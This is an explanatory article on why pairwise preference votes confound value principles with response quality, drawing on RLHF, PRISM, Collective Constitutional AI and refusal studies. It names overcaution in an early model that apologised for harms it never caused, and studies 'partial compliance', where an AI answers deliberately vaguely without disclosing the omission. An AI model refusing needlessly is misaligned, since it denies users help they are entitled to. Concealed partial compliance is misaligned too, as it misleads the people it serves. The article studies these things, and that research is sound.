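# Helpfulness and competence confounds when AI responses are compared on a value principle

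## What is compared when people judge two AI responses against a principle?

Developers of AI chatbots often find out what people want by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. The votes serve as training data. Some developers also treat them as evidence about values, such as how candid or cautious people want an AI to be. This evidence is hard to interpret because an answer that respects a value usually differs from the alternative in other ways. It may be shorter, vaguer or less useful to the person who asked, and people may be voting on those differences.

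### From a principle to training data

A principle here is a short statement of how an AI should behave, such as "Say plainly when you are unsure." Companies publish collections of these principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a few absolute instructions for the company's models and many defaults that a user can change. It lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage when a model gets something wrong, such as a medication dosage.

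A response pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, shown side by side to a person (the rater), who chooses between them. When the comparison is about a principle, one answer is a principle-following response and the other is a principle-violating response. The rater's recorded choice is called a preference label.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, describes early work in which raters compared two answers on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, so the training data records only which answer won, not the rater's reasons.

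A reward model turns these labels into a score that developers can optimise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then ask raters to compare the model's outputs, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use those comparisons to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one, and a standard formula converts the gap between them into the probability that a rater would choose the first over the second. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting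 point.

The votes affect the chatbot only through the reward model's score. If raters chose an answer because it was candid, the reward model may learn to score candour, but the label would look the same if they had chosen the answer for its length. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and every answer shown may be wrong.

### Votes on statements and rankings of responses

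Two public consultations, both of which set out to learn how people want AI to behave, collected quite different things.

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the American public to help write a constitution (a list of principles) for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 US adults took part, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography. On Polis, a platform for online deliberation, participants saw statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

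After moderation, 275 statements remained, and the organisers looked for those with support across the whole sample. Participants fell into two opinion groups based on how they voted. For each statement, the organisers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed high estimated agreement in both groups. One with 90% in one group and 80% in the other (a product of 0.72) would just have missed it.

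Up to this point the public had voted on statements, and nobody had compared any responses. The training method, Constitutional AI, needs principles that can be used to choose between two responses, so the organisers reworded the statements by hand. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) gives the typical template as "Choose the response that is more X". An AI grader then read pairs of responses and decided which was more consistent with the principle. People later talked to the finished models, but they rated them for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether the model's behaviour matched what the public had asked for.

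An episode from that project shows that a response can score well on a principle without being useful. Anthropic found that early versions of the models were annoying. Given the prompt "hey", a model would apologise for its previous responses being inappropriate and harmful, although it had not given any. Too much of the training data was about harmlessness, so the model that scored the responses rewarded harmless ones far more than helpful ones. Even people who agree that an AI should be harmless would probably prefer a simple greeting to that reply.

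In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses without being asked to read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. Each participant saw 5 to 20 of these prompts and, for each, ranked four responses, explained their choice and scored a set of criteria that a response might meet. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, so the study in effect produced a large set of preference labels.

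*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same study, explains that OpenAI first prompted a model to come up with different points of view on the ideal answer. OpenAI then prompted a model to write responses simulating those viewpoints, and picked four at random for each prompt. (The company's original post differs slightly, describing three responses that spanned realistic opinions, plus one from its GPT-4o model.) This is a sensible way to get variety, but each response is a complete answer written from one viewpoint, and nothing in the procedure holds length, detail or confidence equal across viewpoints. A model simulating a cautious adviser will probably write less, and commit to less, than one simulating a blunt friend.

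OpenAI then compared the participants' rankings with those of a reasoning model, which ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports agreement of about 80%, and high agreement on the parts of the Spec about honesty and humility, including expressing uncertainty. That may well reflect public support for the principle. The same agreement would also appear if both the participants and the ranking model preferred better-written answers, and those answers tended to fit the Spec. OpenAI cautions that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

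Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that if they knew only that people preferred one of two OpenAI models on certain prompts, they could think of many explanations, including length, nuance, specificity and confidence. They use the criteria that participants rated and wrote to show why people preferred a response. They later ran a follow-up to test whether scores built from those criteria match the way people rank a response against rewritten versions of it.

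### What enters with the responses

Participants judge different things in the two consultations. Someone who agrees that "the AI should say when it is unsure" is judging a single sentence, and doesn't have to accept a shorter or less useful answer in exchange for the candour. Ranking responses requires them to weigh the candour together with everything else in each answer. A person can therefore agree with the statement and vote against the response that follows it, without changing their mind about the statement.

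In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants rated the importance of eight response attributes before their conversations and then rated the responses they received.

A person's vote on a statement is not necessarily a better measure of their values than their vote on a response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often give answers without holding an opinion. In the classic 1964 study, many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. An "agree" on Polis could also be given without an opinion behind it. The same paper acknowledges that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences.

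It also suggests that raters' preferences are likely to be stable where one response is clearly better than the other. That stability is useful for most purposes, but it is a problem when raters compare responses on a principle. If two responses differ plainly in quality and only subtly in whether they follow the principle, a rater's firmest opinion will be about which is better. Raters also differ in what they mean by "better". Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

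### The tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "My landlord is keeping my whole deposit because of scuff marks on the wall. Is that allowed?" A person then judges two responses against the principle "say plainly when you are unsure".

The first response is short and hedged, meaning that its wording signals uncertainty or limits its claims. It reads, "I'm not sure. It depends on where you live and on what your lease says. You could ask a local tenants' advice service."

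The second response is detailed and confident. "No, it isn't. A landlord may deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, and scuff marks on a wall are ordinary wear. Write to them today, ask for an itemised list of deductions and the receipts, and attach the photos you took when you moved in. Give them fourteen days. If they don't pay, file in small claims court, where the filing fee is low and you don't need a lawyer."

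The first response follows the principle, but the second violates it because the tenant hasn't said where the flat is or how bad the marks are, and both could change the answer. The two responses also differ in other ways.

| What differs | Hedged response | Confident response | Does the principle concern it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of uncertainty | "I'm not sure" | None | **Yes** |
| Length | 23 words | 72 words | No |
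| Verdict | None | "No, it isn't" | No |
| The general rule | Missing | Damage counts, ordinary wear doesn't | No |
| Use of the tenant's facts | None | Applies the rule to the scuff marks | No |
| Next steps | One, in general terms | Letter, receipts, photos, deadline, court | No |
| Tone | Tentative | Assured | No |
| Risk of a wrong claim | Low | Higher | No |

Some of these rows are open to argument. Tone is the closest call because an admission of doubt tends to sound tentative, but a person can say "I don't know how your state treats this" in a steady voice. The verdict belongs under "No" because the principle requires the AI to say that it is unsure, and an unsure adviser can still give a best guess. As for the risk of a wrong claim, a confident answer can be right and still violate the principle if the AI had no good grounds for its confidence.

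Most of the "No" rows concern quality, meaning how well a response serves the request apart from the principle. A high-quality response is correct, relevant, complete and clear. The confident response is better on most of these criteria but may be less correct, which a rater without legal training can't easily check. Tone has more to do with perceived competence, meaning how capable the AI seems from its response, rightly or wrongly.

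If 70 of 100 raters choose the confident response, their labels don't show why they chose it. An analyst who has only those labels might conclude that most people don't want an AI to admit doubt. But the result would be the same if every rater valued candour and also thought that a tenant about to lose a deposit needs to know what to do next, or if half the raters never noticed that one answer was overconfident.

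### The confound, in both directions

A confound here is a second difference between the two responses that varies with the principle and could explain the vote. A difference that raters don't care about doesn't bias the result. A difference that falls at random has little effect over many pairs. For example, if the candid response were longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the effect of length would roughly cancel out. But if the candid response is nearly always shorter, collecting more votes doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

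In the tenant's case the confound hides any support the principle has, but it can also make a principle seem to have support that it lacks. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real pair from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which a tally of votes for and against hedging would count in favour of hedging. But Ramaphosa was the president and Zuma was not, so the rater had sufficient reason to prefer GPT-4's answer even without the hedge.

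The same thing can happen with no rater involved. Lambert describes a way to build pairs automatically, in which a developer prompts a model once with an instruction and once without it, then labels the response that follows the instruction as the chosen one. In his example, the model is asked for a short poem about a goldfish, and the instruction is to start each sentence with the letter g. He remarks that the poem written without the instruction was also of lower quality. If a reward model trained on this pair preferred the chosen poem, that would count as correct even if the model had learned nothing about the letter g and had only picked the better poem.

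## Why does the response that follows the principle often seem less capable?

In the tenant's case, the principle required only an admission of uncertainty, but the response that followed it was also less detailed than the other. Pairs become uneven like this for four main reasons: the response that follows the principle withholds content, readers mistake its hedges for ignorance, it is a refusal written in short stock phrases, or the people who built the pair accidentally weakened one response.

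These causes often occur together, but they need different fixes. A developer can put the missing rule about wear and tear back into the answer to the tenant, but that won't help much if readers are reacting to the words "I'm not sure".

### How readers judge competence

Readers can't observe an AI's competence directly. A tenant who needs to ask a legal question doesn't know enough law to grade the two answers. Psychologists describe this situation with the lens model of judgment, in which a judge infers a hidden quality, such as expertise, from visible cues, such as length, formatting and tone. The judge's accuracy depends on how closely each cue tracks the quality and how much weight the judge gives it. People go wrong when they give a lot of weight to a cue that tracks the quality poorly. For example, confidence may be a reasonable cue in a plumber you have used for years, but a chatbot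 can sound confident when it is wrong.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimates which features of a response go with which impressions, using PRISM data in which participants rated the response they had chosen on attributes such as factuality and helpfulness. When that response was longer than the alternatives, participants tended to see it as more factual and as covering more viewpoints (a standardised association of 0.09 for both). Refusal language went with lower perceived helpfulness (−0.05). Cautious phrases had almost no relation to perceived safety (−0.01), even though the researchers used them as a text measure of safety.

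These associations are weak. They were stronger, at 0.16 for length and factuality and −0.12 for refusal language and helpfulness, when the researchers used the chosen response's own features instead of its differences from the alternatives. Some of this is probably sound inference, since a longer answer often contains more facts. But readers also use cues less related to content. According to *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, users see politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence.

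An overall impression can also change how people judge specific qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be separate judgments. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent better, and didn't realise that their liking for him had influenced those ratings.

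In the PRISM data, models that participants saw as strong on one attribute tended to be seen as strong on the others too. This is consistent with a halo effect, although better models may also be better at most things. If there is a halo effect, telling raters to judge only candour would only partly prevent it, because someone who dislikes a thin answer may also mark it down for candour.

### Withheld content

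Some principles require an AI to leave things out, such as details that would help someone cause harm. In other cases, the person or model writing the response leaves things out even though the principle doesn't require it, because they treat saying less as the safe way to comply. The hedged answer to the tenant is an example of this second case, since the general rule on deposits was never in doubt.

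Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured how people react to different ways of withholding content. They recruited 480 people in the United States through the research-recruitment site Prolific. Each participant used four chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two neutral-sounding questions, imagining a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. One question asked for classic jokes. In the harmless version, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version, someone looking for jokes to turn against particular groups.

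GPT-4o wrote five responses to every question in advance, one for each strategy in the table below. Each participant rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. The 7-point rating scales included helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and frustration.

| Strategy | What the response does | Ratings compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | Largest drop, especially in helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again |
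| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | Smaller drop than direct refusal; slightly better than redirection, particularly on transparency |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | Smaller drop than direct refusal |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention the omission | Less than half the drop of direct refusal on every positive measure |
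| Full compliance | Answers completely | Highest |

Participants preferred full compliance whatever motive they had imagined. The motive had almost no effect on their ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched their expectations. Among the four ways of holding back, partial compliance did best, cutting negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

Partial compliance gives more information than a flat refusal and doesn't openly decline the request. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. Redirection also gives some information, but it openly declines the request, and it scored worse than partial compliance. This suggests that people dislike the refusal itself as well as the missing information, although the lower score may also be because redirection tends to move to a safer topic.

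Partial compliance is also difficult to use in a response pair because readers don't learn that anything is missing. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they describe the effect as an illusion of compliance. If a developer pairs such a response with a full answer to find out whether people value caution, the two also differ in honesty. People may rate the cautious response fairly well because they haven't noticed the caution. Redirection is closer to an honest version of partial compliance, and its lower scores suggest that concealment may account for some of partial compliance's advantage.

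A halo effect may also have influenced the ethical ratings. The response strategy strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive behind the request. Participants may have believed that complying was right, but they may also have rated a response as more ethical because it gave them what they wanted. An analyst who assumes the ratings reflect only participants' values would miss the second possibility.

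Automated judges ranked the responses differently. Zheng and colleagues scored them with five reward models and GPT-4o, and partial compliance often ranked last among the refusal strategies. Several of these judges ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious.

The human participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check that they stayed in role. Participants also rated one response at a time, so the experiment measured how each strategy comes across, not how often people would choose it over another.

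### Hedges that readers take for ignorance

A hedge can make an answer seem less competent than an otherwise comparable answer without one. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read records of a puzzle task in which a Helper gives instructions and a Worker places the pieces out of the Helper's sight. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely the Worker was to be correct and how confident it seemed. When the Worker's message described the move in detail, the average ratings were 67.3 for correctness and 85.7 for confidence. When the message also included a hedge, they were 56.1 and 58.5.

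Readers had good reason to give the lower ratings, because the Worker placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in these puzzles. Those who saw hedged messages were also better at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw a generic message. A hedge can therefore lower perceived competence by giving readers accurate information about the AI. But a rater can appreciate that warning and still vote for the AI that seems to know more.

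Explicit confidence labels have a smaller effect. Participants in *When Should I Trust This* (2026) rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Each answer carried an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the indicators affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did. The indicators had a smaller effect on trust.

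Earlier experiments support this. Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made them less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested, although models hedge far more in Japanese than in German or Mandarin.

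More confidence does not always make a better impression. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied detail and confidence separately, so that a hedged answer could be as detailed as a confident one. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also strengthened or weakened beliefs, but were less effective at getting people to switch sides.

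Some participants moved away from the AI's position instead. This was more common when the AI expressed low confidence, and often they had misunderstood which side it was on. Belief change isn't the same as perceived competence, but readers are unlikely to be impressed by an answer if they can't tell what it claims. This problem is worse in the tenant's hedged response, which gives no verdict.

The wording of the hedge seems to matter a good deal. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found in 2018 that people thought less of human advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability. If the same holds for chatbots, "I'm not sure" will make the tenant's adviser seem less competent than "that depends on how deep the marks are", although both express uncertainty.

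A mild hedge may instead go unnoticed. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated medical chatbots as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative answers was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." If a developer relies on "probably" to mark the principle-following response, raters could see no difference on the principle and vote on quality alone.

There is still little experimental evidence on this. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, includes only three papers on how AI systems express confidence, with an average sample of 151 people. A blunt "I'm not sure" probably does make a response seem less capable, but the size of that effect in an ordinary side-by-side vote is much less certain.

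### Short and formulaic refusals

When a principle calls for a refusal, models tend to refuse bluntly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses using categories from the study of human refusals. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, an expression of sympathy or a roundabout explanation. The models mostly refused outright, and most of them justified the refusal on ethical grounds, which blames the person asking. Two of the researchers also coded a sample by hand and found no softening hedges in its 77 refusals.

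When the models refused, they often suggested or provided a safer alternative. But a rater who votes against a refusal may be objecting to its lecturing tone. Suppose a novelist asks how a con artist would win a widow's trust, and the model replies, "I can't help with deceiving vulnerable people." The novelist might accept a limit on detail but still resent the accusation. This response differs from a friendly full answer in caution, content and courtesy.

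In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared one-sentence refusals with both correct and incorrect answers. Their 599 US participants each read 18 questions on ordinary subjects such as law and health, with one AI response per question. One question was whether a lawyer in the US may lie for a client. Some responses were correct, which the researchers call genuine, and others were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals. In each refusal, the AI said it was unable to answer, and for some groups it briefly gave a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

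Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Genuine answers averaged about 3.75 and hallucinations about 3.0. Unexplained refusals averaged 1.23 when there were two among the 18 responses, and 1.24 when there were four. Adding a reason raised the average to 1.91 with two refusals but only to 1.41 with four, and the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

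Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the genuine answers, at about 3.1 against 3.9 on another 5-point scale, but still found them much more satisfying than a refusal. This suggests that raters may not reward an AI for admitting its limits, even when they can see that the alternative is doubtful. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, voters also substantially penalize refusals on ethical grounds.

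Refusing also didn't make people see the AI as more careful, since they rated its other answers as no more accurate than answers from an AI that never refused. They thought the AI was much less confident when it refused, by about 46 points out of 100, and giving a reason didn't reliably change that.

Overall ratings of the AI, averaged over qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people with a strong desire for definite answers, who preferred the AI that never refused. So most people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the AI as a whole. A preference label records only the reaction to the response, which is the harsher of the two judgments.

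The study's design put refusals at a disadvantage. Every question had a correct answer that an AI could have given, and the refusals offered nothing in its place. A refusal might do better if the question were unanswerable or if the refusal pointed to a good source. The participants also never saw a refusal and an answer to the same question side by side.

### Weaknesses introduced when the pair is made

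Some quality gaps have nothing to do with the principle and come from the way somebody produced the responses.

The most obvious reason is that the two responses come from different models. A developer might take cautious responses from a small model that happens to hedge a lot and bold ones from a larger model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that, in the PRISM ratings, the model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen together accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings among responses to the same prompt. Adding twelve measured features of the text, including length and formatting, raised this only to 25.6%. Some of a model's effect comes from those features, since some models habitually write more than others. Even so, people comparing responses from two different models will tend to vote on the models rather than the principle.

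An awkward instruction can weaken a response even when the same model writes both responses. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce partial compliance, which they defined as including vagueness and ambiguity, so a model that follows the instruction well will write an unclear answer. If the aim was only to withhold dangerous details, they could have asked for a clear answer without them. Nahar and colleagues generated their false answers more carefully. They gave the model the question and its verified correct answer, then asked for a false counterpart, which kept the two answers similar in subject and format.

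Extra revision is harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes a finished answer about a drug interaction and asks the model to revise it so that it admits uncertainty. The revised answer has then had a round of editing that the original hasn't. During that round, the model may drop an example, flatten the tone or add a disclaimer to every paragraph, none of which the principle required. It may also correct a mistake or tidy the structure, which gives the revised answer an advantage unrelated to the principle.

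Developers can avoid these problems by changing how they produce the pair of responses. Rewriting can't remove every loss of helpfulness, because some principles do require an AI to be less useful to the user.

### When following the principle makes a response look better

Suppose the principle is "present the main sides of a contested question", and someone asks whether rent control works. The response that follows the principle covers lower rents for existing tenants, the effect on new building and the risk that landlords neglect repairs. The other response argues only from the effect on new building. The first response is longer, contains more facts and is more useful to someone preparing for a debate, so even a person who doesn't care about balance could easily prefer it.

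In the PRISM ratings, phrases that signal several viewpoints were associated with higher perceived diversity of viewpoints, but no more strongly than length was. Readers may therefore credit a long answer with balance partly because it is long.

A principle that tells an AI to cite its sources has a similar advantage. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were more receptive to answers that included concrete evidence or cited external sources. People who vote for the sourced answer might believe that an AI should show its evidence, or they might just prefer the answer with more in it.

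Hedging can sometimes even improve the impression a response makes. Wu and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which appropriately expressed uncertainty produced more trust and satisfaction than either too little confidence or too much. In a small experiment described by Aalborg University, the 24 participants generally found confident answers more credible, but some thought the chatbot seemed more honest and humble when it admitted doubt, and one lost trust immediately when it was too assertive. These participants were responding to candour itself. Because that is a reaction to the value, a developer who removed every difference in how capable the two responses seemed would risk removing it along with the confound.

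## How much do raters reward quality rather than the value?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how people perceived a single response. Four larger analyses use votes and ratings from people comparing responses, and quality matters a great deal in all four. People who explain a choice mention helpfulness about five times as often as their values, longer and better-formatted answers earn higher ratings, and refusals lose by wide margins. It is much harder to tell how much the value influenced any particular vote.

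### The reasons people give

PRISM participants wrote feedback after each conversation, typically about 25 words. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4, to sort the reasons participants gave in this feedback for preferring some responses to others. They picked 200 participants at random and kept 775 conversations in which PRISM had asked people to discuss their values or a controversial subject. Values ought to matter more in these conversations than in one about a recipe.

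The model could assign several reasons to the same feedback, but only ones the person had stated. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7% of the feedback, factuality in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and the presentation of several viewpoints in 11.7%. Agreement with the person's own values appeared in 11.4%.

Yao and colleagues checked whether people cite values more often when the two responses differ more in their values. GPT-5.4 listed up to five value principles that each response endorsed, and the researchers calculated the distance between the two lists and used it to sort the pairs into four groups. The share of feedback citing values was 5.7% for the most similar pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the next two groups, and 10.4% for the most different pairs.

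If the groups are roughly equal in size, each has about 194 conversations, and the percentages correspond to roughly 11, 30, 27 and 20 of them. The rise after the first group is too large to be due to chance, but the later decline could easily be noise. So people seem to mention values more once the responses differ noticeably, but there is no sign that they do so even more when the difference is larger still.

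The last group is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the researchers set the distance to its maximum when GPT-5.4 found values in only one of the two responses. A refusal or a bare list of facts may endorse no value, so some of the pairs counted as furthest apart may pair an answer that has a viewpoint with one that has very little in it. People comparing those would naturally talk about helpfulness.

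The 11.4% covers only agreement with the person's own values or cultural perspective. A principle could also require balance or care, but someone who voted for a balanced answer would appear under "several viewpoints", and someone who voted for a careful one under "safety". A person who liked an honest "I don't know" might fit none of the seven labels. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a principle decides a vote, although it suggests that people usually have quality in mind.

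PRISM participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how much each of seven attributes had mattered in their choice of a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports averages of 82.6 for helpfulness, 79.4 for factuality and 67.0 for reflecting the participant's values. The gap between helpfulness and values is far smaller here than in the written feedback, even though these averages include ordinary conversations as well as value-laden ones.

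Both methods have a weakness. People writing 25 words leave out whatever doesn't come to mind, while people shown a slider marked "values" may give values some credit simply because the slider is there. The slider ratings closely followed how well participants thought the response had done on the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but hardly followed measurable differences between the responses (only 0.045 for length). Someone who says they chose an answer for its helpfulness is probably sincere, but may not know that its length helped to create that impression.

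### Length and other features the survey left out

Researchers can use ratings to look for influences that people don't mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

The researchers measured twelve features of each response. Seven were rough text measures of attributes from PRISM's opening survey. For safety, for example, they counted phrases such as "consult a" and "risk". The other five had no counterpart in the survey, and length was one of them. They then treated each rating as a sum:

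rating = conversation + features of the text + model + position on screen + error

The conversation term absorbs anything that affects every answer to a prompt, such as a generous rater or an easy question. The model term absorbs how much better or worse each model's answers are rated on average. The features can then explain only the score differences between answers to the same prompt that the models' usual ratings don't predict.

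The table shows how much the rating changes with a typical difference in each feature (one standard deviation among answers to the same prompt).

| Feature | Survey attribute it was meant to measure | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusal phrases and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
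| Coherence | Well written | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Reflects my values | +0.83 |
| Phrases that signal several viewpoints | Several viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Caution phrases | Safe | +0.05 |
| Numbers and names per 100 words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |

Adding the seven text measures of surveyed attributes explained 3.1 percentage points more of the differences in ratings than the model and screen position alone. Adding the five features not covered by the survey instead explained 3.6 points more, so these features were at least as closely tied to ratings as the measures of surveyed attributes.

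Participants rated safety as important in the survey, at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but caution phrases had almost no effect on their ratings of responses. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure safety, because a sensible warning about mixing two medicines and a pointless one in a cake recipe both add to the count. The effect could be near zero because raters are indifferent to caution, or because they welcome it in some answers and resent it in others. These results therefore don't establish that people say they want safety and then reward length.

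A second analysis supports the view that the measure is the problem. The researchers gave each model a safety score based on other participants' impressions, then checked who favoured the models with high scores. Participants who put more weight on safety in the survey rated those models higher, by 0.88 points per standard deviation of stated importance (standard error 0.27), but showed no clear preference for caution phrases. For the attribute "reflects my values", even the scores based on impressions showed no clear link (0.17, standard error 0.29).

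These results suggest that ratings partly reflect what people care about, but also reflect a great deal else. The models' scores on different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92. After an attempt to remove this shared impression of quality, the average link between people's priorities and their ratings fell from 0.93 to 0.29.

A preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Using search rules, the researchers found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers in their written feedback, and 7% asked for shorter ones. A manual check showed that the rules missed most such requests, so the real figures are higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also rewarded length less in later ones. For many raters, then, a longer answer was a better one. Length is therefore a stronger confound for principles that tend to shorten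 an answer.

Differences between models that the adjustment didn't remove may still explain some of the length effect. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which is a fairer test. Longer answers still scored higher there, but by only 1.84 points, and refusal phrases lowered scores by 0.81. Similarity to the participant's self-description, the only feature meant to capture personal values, no longer made any difference.

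All of these figures are associations from one dataset. The models date from late 2023, and PRISM limited the length of their answers so tightly that about one in eight stopped mid-sentence. The penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial subjects than in ordinary ones. Raters may accept reticence more readily on abortion than on a travel question, or the full answers may have been less useful on controversial subjects.

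### Differences that nobody specified in advance

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that first identifies how the responses in a dataset differ and then tests which differences predict raters' votes. Because researchers don't choose the differences in advance, the method can find ones they hadn't thought to measure.

The method first converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's embedding from the other's to represent the difference between them. People can't interpret the resulting numbers directly, so the researchers train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them from a limited set of features. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. With so few features, the network has to learn differences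 that recur across many pairs.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "refuses user's request". A second language model applies candidate descriptions to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep a feature only if those judgments correlate with the network's values for that feature.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the vote:

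P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly response A shows the feature than response B does, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures the association between the feature and the vote when the two responses are equally long.

The change in win rate that Movva and colleagues calculate from β is easy to misread. A figure of −31 points means that A's chance of winning is 31 points lower when A has the feature than when B has it. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, those two chances should add up to about 100%, so the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time at equal length. The last column of the table converts the other figures the same way.

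| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 40% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 60% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
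| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 | 51% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose where the other uses a list | −48 | 26% |

HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. In Community Alignment, a more recent dataset, people chose among four answers that one model had written to reflect diverse values.

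Layout has the largest effect in the table. In Community Alignment, a response in prose lost to one with a list about three times out of four, which is a bigger disadvantage than refusing was on Chatbot Arena. If cautious responses tend to be written as paragraphs and bold ones as numbered plans, layout alone could make raters appear to strongly oppose caution.

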